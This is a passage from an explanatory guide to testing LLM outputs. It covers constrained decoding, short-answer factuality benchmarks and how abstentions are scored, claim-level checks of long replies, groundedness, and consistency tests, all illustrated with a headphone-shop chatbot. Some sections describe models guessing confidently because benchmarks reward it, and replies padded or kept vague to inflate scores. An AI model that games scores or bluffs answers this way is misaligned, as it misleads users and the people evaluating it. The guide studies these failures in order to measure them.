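The two runs may also have used different prompts. The prompt in Ray's appendix names the calendar tool but none of the fields, yet without enforcement the model got every field name right in all 200 entries. It is unlikely to have guessed names such as `duration_minutes` every time, so the actual prompt probably contained more. If the two runs didn't receive the same extra information, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

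The software may also be at fault. Ray had to patch one program before it would run, and SmolLM2's results on the main tasks differed between programs. Almost all the calendar errors were in one number that the model only had to copy, whereas a general loss of ability would probably have affected names, dates and topics as well.

A tester can check this directly by feeding each of the 200 entries written without enforcement, token by token, to the constrained decoding software. If the software blocks any entry that the validator accepts, it is over-constrained. If it accepts them all, and the model still writes something else at temperature 0 with the same prompt, the system that runs the model has a fault.

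The calendar result is therefore weak evidence that masking itself damages a model's answers. It is better evidence that turning on enforcement can damage a working system, because the mask comes as part of a particular program with its own rules about order and spacing.

Large models can have the same problem. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 models on the same prompts with and without a provider's JSON mode, at temperature 0. In JSON mode, Hermes 4 405B's first-attempt success rate fell from 92.5% to 35.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 0% to 75%. The test used only four cases, each repeated ten times, so these percentages are a poor guide to other tasks. But a developer who tested either model only without JSON mode would have missed the change.

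### Letting the model reason first

Both sides of the dispute broadly recommend letting the model solve the problem in ordinary text and enforcing the format only on the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second step. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a method that does both in one reply, starting the mask only after the reasoning. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.8% this way, compared with 63.4% when it had to reason inside a JSON field under the mask.

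The order of the shop's fields matters for the same reason. `returnable` comes first, so unless the model has reasoned beforehand, it has to output true or false before comparing 40 days with 30. The developer could let the model reason before the object begins, or add a `reason` field at the start and change the schema to allow it.

Whichever the developer chooses, a fair test would run the same questions and prompt with enforcement on and off, and count wrong values separately from faulty JSON. Suppose 100 questions produce these results:

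| Outcome | Enforcement off | Enforcement on |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming and right | 80 | 84 |
| Conforming but wrong | 5 | 16 |
| Not conforming | 15 | 0 |

Enforcing the format gives four more customers the right answer, but 11 more the wrong one. If the shop can retry the 15 unreadable replies or pass them to its staff, it may do better without enforcement.

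## How do tests check a short factual answer, and how should they score "I don't know"?

A wrong answer from the shop's chatbot misleads the customer, but an unreadable reply or "I don't know" doesn't. Many tests of factual accuracy, meaning whether an output's claims match the world, therefore use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The simplest of these tests use questions with one short answer.

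### Questions with one stable answer

In 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno.

A question has to specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two right answers, Chicago and a law firm, so the annotators who wrote the questions had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also has to stay the same over time. A question about the headphones shop's return period would fail because the shop could change its policy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) allows questions about facts that change if they include a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?", and the shop's tester could also add a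 date.

A second annotator answered each SimpleQA question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of them, and ChatGPT marked 56 answers wrong. ChatGPT had misgraded 15 of these, and the third person had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 revealed faults in the test, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance.

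ChatGPT grades models' replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, using a page of instructions with examples. If the question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

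### How Google repaired the question set

*SimpleQA Verified*, by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), reports more problems. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original set | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
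| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions that are ambiguous or have conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

Most of the questions were cut for reasons other than wrong answers. Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions, 12% of those left at that point, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. This is well above the original estimate of 3%, possibly because of how they had selected questions earlier. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and good models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong.

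They also corrected some references and added an acceptable range to many of the numerical ones. Counts up to 50 generally have to match exactly, so the shop's 30 days would need an exact match. Medium-sized numbers can be off by about 1%, and numbers above 10,000 by about 5%. The ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Some ranges are generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 counts as correct.

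### Replies that are hard to grade

To find borderline replies, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the ones whose grades varied most. They rewrote the grading instructions to settle several of these cases. The next table shows how invented replies about the shop would be graded under the old and new instructions. The question is "How many days do customers have to return headphones?", and the reference answer is 30 days.

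| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days, and we pay the postage." (The shop doesn't.) | Unclear | Correct |
| "I think it's 30 days, but I'm not sure." | Correct | Correct |
| "It's either 30 or 60 days." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Probably 60 days, but please check." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "30 weeks." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "30 days from the date on your receipt, so keep it safe." | Correct | Correct |

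Under the original rules, a reply with the false claim about postage was neither correct nor incorrect. A correct reply had to be free of incorrect information, but an incorrect one had to contradict the reference, "30 days", which doesn't cover postage. The new instructions tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) instead marks a reply incorrect if it adds a false claim.

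Ignoring the aside makes sense if the test measures whether a model can recall one fact. The shop needs replies that customers can rely on, so its test should fail this reply. But a grader given only "30 days" as its reference can't check the aside about postage, so the tester would also have to supply the postage policy. Longer replies, with many claims to check, need a different procedure.

Under the new rule on hedging, a reply can mention several candidate answers but must settle on one. Otherwise it counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) instead marks conflicting answers as incorrect, which affects the score if the test penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

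Neither version of the SimpleQA instructions has an example of a wrong unit, but "30 weeks" is incorrect under the general rule because it contradicts "30 days". "30" alone is correct because the question already specifies days. A simple program that extracted only the number would accept both "30 weeks" and "30". Converting the answer to days before comparing it would fix this and also let the program accept "720 hours".

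### Eight classes instead of three

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) divides replies more finely. One of its examples is the request "Name three cities in Europe". The replies below are invented, and the reference answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

| Class, from best to worst | Reply |
|---|---|
| Exact | "Paris, Rome and Madrid" |
| Equivalent | "The capitals of France, Italy and Spain" |
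| Alternative but correct | "Oslo, Vienna and Athens" |
| Correct with valid additions | "Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals" |
| Partial | "Paris and Rome" |
| Correct with false additions | "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Tokyo" |
| Invalid | "Tokyo, Lima and Cairo" |
| Contradictory | "Europe has no cities" |

The top three classes count as equally good. The rest of the order is partly a matter of choice, and Yotkova and colleagues let testers change it, for example if they prefer a short partial answer to a long complete one.

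The CAP-Correctness dataset has 8,827 examples based on questions from school and university tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each answer to fit an assigned class. People classified 1,638 of the answers, and their agreement with the assigned classes was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one person classified each answer, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

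The researchers used the dataset to test whether automatic scores put better answers above worse ones. Their own score, CAP, first turns the reference and the reply into full statements. A small model then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral case):

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → reply) + 0.15 × D(reply → reference)

D = P(implies) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

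When two answers came from classes of different rank, CAP gave the better one the higher score 77.7% of the time. COMET, a score designed for translations, did so 61.1% of the time, and a ROUGE score did so 55.4% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The comparison left out LLM judges, so we can't tell from it whether CAP is better than the kind of grader SimpleQA uses.

CAP did much worse than chance at one distinction, ranking correct answers with valid additions above partial answers only 16.3% of the time. This is because its formula gives a weight of 0.85 to whether the reference implies the answer, and only 0.15 to whether the answer implies the reference. The reference "Paris, Rome and Madrid" implies the partial answer "Paris and Rome", but not the reverse. If the small model classified both directions correctly with probability 1, the partial answer would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3,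 or about 0.90. A longer answer implies the reference, but the reference doesn't imply the extra details, so that answer would score only 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41.

Annotators also classified about 1,000 real replies from each of three models. Between 114 and 225 replies per model were correct with valid additions, while 6 to 16 were correct with false ones. For short questions like these, how a test grades correct answers with valid additions therefore affects many more replies than how it grades those with false additions. False additions might be more common in ordinary chat, because the prompt in this experiment asked for concise answers without elaboration.

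### When is a guess worth making?

After grading the replies, the tester has to decide how many points each grade is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above 0, which means p has to be greater than k(1 − p). Rearranging gives

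p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The shop could base k on its costs. Suppose that, compared with passing a question to the staff, a right answer from the chatbot saves £2 and a wrong one costs £6. The penalty k is then 6/2, or 3, and the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

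If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so without a penalty it scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose almost a whole point on average.

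Kalai and colleagues argue that this is an important reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after all their training. Developers compete on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that the researchers examined give no credit for abstaining. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Adding a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh this, in their view, so the main benchmarks should change. Each question would state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t / (1 − t), which is the rule above in reverse. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

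The results for two older models on SimpleQA Verified show the effect of a penalty. The points in the table are calculated from the percentages that Haas and colleagues report, assuming the models would have replied the same way if they had known about the penalty.

| Result | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Incorrect | 16.3% | 69.1% |
| Not attempted | 64.5% | 3.1% |
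| F1 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, k = 0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, k = 1 | 2.9 | −41.3 |
| Points per 100 questions, k = 3 | −29.7 | −179.5 |

Gemini scores higher than the other model without a penalty, but much lower with one. With a penalty of 3, both models would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

F1, the main score for both versions of SimpleQA, hides the difference between the two models. It combines the share of all questions that a model got right with the share of its attempts that were right, and works out as

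F1 = 2C / (2C + 2I + A)

where C, I and A are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Wei and colleagues point out that this always rewards a guess with a better than 50% chance of being right. The threshold is usually even lower. Writing D for 2C + 2I + A, an attempt at one more question gives an expected F1 of (2C + 2p) / (D + 2), while abstaining gives 2C / (D + 1). The attempt is better if p is above C / (D + 1), or about half the model's current F1. Both models in the table would therefore gain from any guess with more than about a 14% chance of being right.

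### Should every test penalise wrong answers?

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy when a test gives credit only for right answers, but the proof doesn't show how strongly benchmarks influence real models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. If benchmark scoring were the main influence, models from competing companies would probably decline at more similar rates.

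Epoch AI, a research organisation, also encourages guessing, because it wants to compare models' knowledge. A model that often declines may be able to answer more questions correctly than its score reflects. Since August 2026 Epoch AI has added to each question a message that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The change makes the test a better measure of knowledge, but the shop can't use the results to tell how often a model will mislead customers when nobody has told it to guess.

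Penalties also work as intended only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their answers, and all of them consistently overstated it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a group of answers but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 3 × 0.4).

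Kalai and colleagues accept that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally it would reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that depends on how the model is used. They argue that a stated threshold is at least fair, because every model can adjust to it. They also concede that three grades are crude. Answers of 31 days and 300 days for a return period are both graded incorrect, though the shop would much prefer its chatbot to say 31.

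Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools get almost everything on SimpleQA Verified right. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful. Outside factual questions, a guess can be worth encouraging. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, gives the example of writing new software, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

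### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis built a test that does penalise wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The models answer without search and are instructed in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

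A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. A partially correct reply is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. The 2025 grading instructions were not entirely consistent about this. In them, "100.2 million" counted as correct for a reference of 100 million, but "28.1 million" counted as only partially correct for 28 million.

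The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 study scored above 0, so a model that abstained every time would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a smaller penalty.

The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

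Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so a more accurate model can have a higher rate, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions and no partially correct replies.

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 300 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 140 |
| Not attempted | 80 | 560 |
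| Accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| Index | 68 | 16 |
| Hallucination rate | 120/200 = 60% | 140/700 = 20% |

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer, not how often a user will receive a wrong answer. X's rate is three times as high as Y's, even though X gives a wrong answer 12% of the time and Y does so 14% of the time.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort is also 4% on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

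Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on that board, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong. It did not give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, and wrong replies account for about 12 of those 21 points, so its hallucination rate must be about 57%. This makes it a real case much like X.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate if it usually abstains. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same version.

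Hallucination rates from different organisations may differ even more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI put the model's rate at 4.2% in its launch post and later changed it to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). A gap that large suggests that the two tests measure different things, and a buyer would need to know which questions and denominator each figure is based on.

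Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that abstained from every question would get nothing for accuracy but the full 5% for avoiding hallucination. Such a model would be useless to the shop, because staff would still have to answer every customer.

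## How do tests check a long answer, or one that must follow a source?

A short factual answer usually contains one claim. A longer reply may contain dozens, some true and some false, so a single grade of correct or incorrect gives the developer little information. Many systems also give the model a source to answer from, such as a policy page, and a reply can agree with its source and still be false.

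### Groundedness and factual accuracy

Groundedness means that the source text given to the model supports the output's claims, whether or not that text is true. Suppose the headphones shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updated the policy page that its software puts in the prompt. Reply C, which promises 60 days, is grounded in the old page but false. Reply A is true, but the page doesn't support it.

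| Claim in the reply | Grounded in the old page? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our return period is 60 days." | Yes | No |
| "Our return period is 30 days." | No | Yes |
| "Our return period is 90 days." | No | No |

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. If the model copied 60 days from the old page, the shop has to correct the page. If the page gives 30 and the model writes 60, the developer has to change the prompt or the model. A test of groundedness alone would pass C, while a test of truth alone would fail it without showing which fix is needed.

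### Splitting a reply into claims

Tests of long replies often check one claim at a time, against either a supplied source or outside evidence. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) made this approach popular. It splits a biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (Jerry Wei et al., 2024) uses web search instead and also rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone.

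Suppose the shop's chatbot writes a longer reply to the customer who bought her headphones 40 days ago.

| Sentence | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry the headphones weren't right for you." | None |
| "Our return period is 30 days, and it starts on the day of purchase." | The shop's return period is 30 days. The shop's return period starts on the day of purchase. |
| "It ended ten days ago." | The return period for the customer's headphones ended ten days ago. |
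| "Please keep your receipt for the guarantee." | None, or: The guarantee requires a receipt. |

The checker then finds evidence for each claim, and a judge, usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports it. The policy page is enough for the first two claims, but the third also needs the order date.

*MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, treats sympathy as unverifiable and notes that instructions are hard to compare with a source. Leaving every instruction out of the check would be risky for the shop, because a customer could reasonably infer from the last sentence that the guarantee requires a receipt. Extracting claims can turn such text into statements. In *VeriFact* (2025), a study of clinical notes, 19.8% of the sentences from human-written text could not be judged as statements, compared with 0.4% of the claims a model extracted from it.

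Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have a model identify relationships such as cause, time and negation before it splits a sentence. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also restores missing times, causes and comparisons. If the extractor drops a small word, turning "Our return period is normally 30 days" into "The return period is 30 days", the misleading reply will pass. The prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) makes the model copy the exact words behind each claim, which would let a person notice the missing "normally".

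### How a reply can score well by saying little

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. With N claims, of which S have support,

Precision = S / N

SAFE adds a form of recall, based on a target number of facts, K:

Recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the usual F1 score, calculated from precision and this form of recall.

Suppose a customer asks for a full explanation of the returns process, and a good answer would contain 16 facts. A reply makes 10 claims, 8 of them supported. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. The table compares it with two replies written to exploit the scores.

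| Reply | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Original with ten safe facts added | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Recall gives a one-sentence reply a low score, but it also rewards padding. This formula counts supported claims whether or not anyone wanted them, so a fact such as "The shop sells headphones" counts towards the 16.

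The extractor can also inflate the number of claims it counts in a reply. Magomere and colleagues found that a FActScore prompt produced about 23 claims per input on average, compared with 8 for their own method. Many of the FActScore prompt's claims overlapped, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". If true statements split into more claims than false ones, precision rises without any change to the reply.

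### Which facts did the reply leave out?

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces the target number with a list of specific facts. Its system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and checks which ones the reply covers. If the list has 16 facts and includes all eight supported claims from the original reply, adding ten irrelevant facts to the reply still raises precision to 0.9 but leaves recall at 0.5. F1 is then 0.64, compared with 0.95 with the target number.

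They also weight the facts by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, r, and for salience, s, which is how central the fact is to the topic. With equal weights,

Importance = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

Weighted recall = importance of the covered facts / importance of all the facts

For example, the shop's list might have four facts.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
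|---|---|---|---|
| The return period is 30 days | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| It starts on the day of purchase | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| The customer needs the receipt | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Refunds go to the original card | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A reply with only the first fact and a reply with only the last fact both have an ordinary recall of 0.25, but weighted recall is 0.40 for the first reply and 0.10 for the second.

The researchers tested six models on 183 requests for biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two broader collections, LongFact and LongForm. These are the unweighted results for two of the models:

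| Prompts | GPT-4o mini, precision | GPT-4o mini, recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, precision | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 13.3% | 9.1% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% | 28.6% | 44.4% |
| LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true of all six models on biographies and LongForm, but three had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, and writing more was an inefficient way to cover the rest. On LongFact, Gemini made about 8.1 claims for every listed fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

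The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most claims in the study, so a precision of 13.3% doesn't mean that the other 86.7% were false. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, also had GPT-4o mini write biographies, but compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article and graded 65% correct. The two studies covered different people, but much of the gap probably comes from the evidence and how the judges used it. A test should therefore report contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones. If the shop's page doesn't mention postage, "We pay the postage" is unsupported even if it is true.

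### How large should a claim be?

The size of the unit being graded can change the score a great deal. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail fails a whole sentence.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the extractor reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the judge might compare it with a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments. If the extractor keeps everything in one claim, the whole claim fails when the year is wrong, even if the population is right.

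TriQua separates the core statement from qualifiers such as the year and the exclusion, but keeps them attached so that the judge sees the context. Each part counts as one unit, so a mistake in the year alone gives a score of 2/3. On 157 biographies that people had already checked, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average. This is a small improvement over VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside the claim (9.0 points), and RefChecker, which splits them into separate facts (8.5 points).

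Judging a claim whole sometimes works better than splitting it into parts. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with their evidence. Judging each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller model as judge, the whole-claim method scored 87.6% and TriQua scored 83.5%. TriQua was too strict because it rejected an entire claim if any one part was rejected.

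*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. It maps the links between the people, places and things in a sentence. If the links form one compact network, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the judge checks the links separately and runs a new search for any part it can't settle.

The researchers compared ElementCheck with VeriScore and a faster method, FastFact, on 2,468 sentences that all three could grade. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that a method grades correctly, averaged across the classes. With three classes (supported, refuted and not enough evidence), ElementCheck scored 57%, VeriScore 52% and FastFact 48%. When the researchers merged the last two classes, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74%. ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore therefore comes mainly from distinguishing refuted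 claims from those without enough evidence. ElementCheck also needed only 26 model calls and 21 searches per response, while SAFE needed 125 and 94.

### Mistakes in extraction and judgement

Modern models can extract claims quite reliably. Bouchard and colleagues manually checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted from 15 responses. One claim misrepresented the response, 13 didn't make sense on their own, and the model missed three other claims. Smaller extractors may need more checking. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) examined 50 sets of claims from a small model trained for the task. The model split facts too finely in 12 sets, left separate facts joined in 8 and invented a claim in 3.

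The judge may make more serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their checker without its second search, which looks for evidence on the unsettled parts. This version recognised 95% of the supported sentences but only 16% of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy was still 79%, because most of the sentences were supported. When given 20 search results instead of 10, it caught only 11% of the unsupported sentences. Adding the second search raised the share caught from 16% to 52%, but it also caused more false alarms, as the share of supported sentences recognised fell from 95% to 89%.

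Small numerical errors are easy to miss. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five wrong. One gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation. None was an outright invention. Of the accepted claims that a second model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random sample. A tester with limited time could therefore have people review the disputed claims first.

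Checkers also raise false alarms. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used models to make doctors' messages more empathetic, then checked the results for invented or lost facts. Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 83.6% of the facts it flagged as invented and 72.7% of those it flagged as lost.

A genuine quotation isn't always good evidence either. *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms in clinical notes, needed a separate check for passages that were in the notes but supported a different finding. The shop could have the same problem if its page allowed 60 days for returning gift cards and the chatbot cited that line in an answer about headphones.

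### How FACTS Grounding treats a reply that avoids the question

FACTS Grounding tests whether models base their answers only on a given document. It is one of four parts of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google's researchers introduced in December 2025. Each prompt contains an instruction to use only the document provided, a request that needs a long answer, and the document itself, which has up to 32,000 tokens and covers a subject such as finance, law or medicine.

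Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each response. A judge marks it accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. This is much stricter than averaging over claims. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being supported, only about 67% of 20-claim responses would pass.

A model could exploit this rule by being vague. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This is supported by the document but doesn't answer the question. The judges therefore also decide whether each response adequately addresses the request. A response that fails this check counts as inaccurate, even if it is fully grounded.

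These are some results from December 2025, for models that now have successors. The last column is for a separate part of the leaderboard, where models answer short factual questions without a document or search.

| Model | Grounding | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
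| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the four parts, 68.8%, but its predecessor was better at grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far worse than o3 at recalling facts but far better at following documents. A shop that gives the model its own policy page would have chosen badly by looking only at the last column.

The judges are a weak point. The researchers compared them with human labels on 320 responses, of which people had marked about 79% as grounded. The reported rates imply these counts:

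| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly rejected, out of 252 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| A judge that accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

The last row, added for comparison, shows why agreement alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The researchers chose these two for their average performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. The judges still make so many mistakes that differences of a few points between models mean little. The confidence intervals of about two points cover only the chance variation from sampling the prompts.

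Another part of the leaderboard uses human-written lists of essential facts to test whether answers to questions about images are complete. A response must include the essential facts and contradict nothing on the list or in the image. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it called the artist's black signature white.

### Do repeated answers agree?

Sometimes the tester has no source or reference answer. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, looks for signs of invention by asking the model the same thing several times. A fact that the model knows well should turn up repeatedly, while an invented detail is likely to change. In the version that worked best overall for Bouchard and colleagues, a small model estimates the probability that each new response implies the claim, and the claim's score is the average:

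Score(claim) = [P(response 1 implies claim) + … + P(response m implies claim)] / m

If all five new responses give a 30-day return period, that claim scores about 1. If only one mentions free postage, that claim scores about 0.2. The low score could mean that the model invented the postage offer, or just that it seldom mentions a true detail.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers to a single question. It first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "30 days" and "thirty days" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

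H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers that all give 30 days have an entropy of 0. If eight give 30 days and two give 60, the entropy is about 0.50, and if five give each, it is 0.69. To use the method on long text, the tester has a model turn each claim into a question, then samples answers to it. This can fail when a question has several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." If asked for her profession, the model might answer comedian, writer or presenter. All of these are true, but the disagreement would make the original claim look doubtful.

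They compared such methods on biographies and on questions about science and geography, using five models. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. Methods that turned claims into questions scored at most 0.65, although earlier work with larger units had better results. Using more than five extra responses brought almost no further improvement.

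These scores are too weak to show whether a particular claim is true, but they can help filter a response. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share that were correct from 72% to about 90%. Because filtering raises precision by leaving fewer claims in the response, a tester should measure recall before and after.

### Does the answer survive a rewording?

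Metamorphic testing changes the question instead of repeating it. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only how the answers to two related questions should compare. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, express this as

P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

Here x is the original input, P(x) is the model's output, f changes the input, and g describes how the output should change. If f only rewords the question, g leaves the answer as it was. The pass rate is the share of tests in which the relation holds. For the shop, the relations could include these:

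| Original question | Changed question | Required relation |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I return headphones I bought 40 days ago?" | "I've had these headphones for 40 days. Is it too late to send them back?" | `returnable` stays the same |
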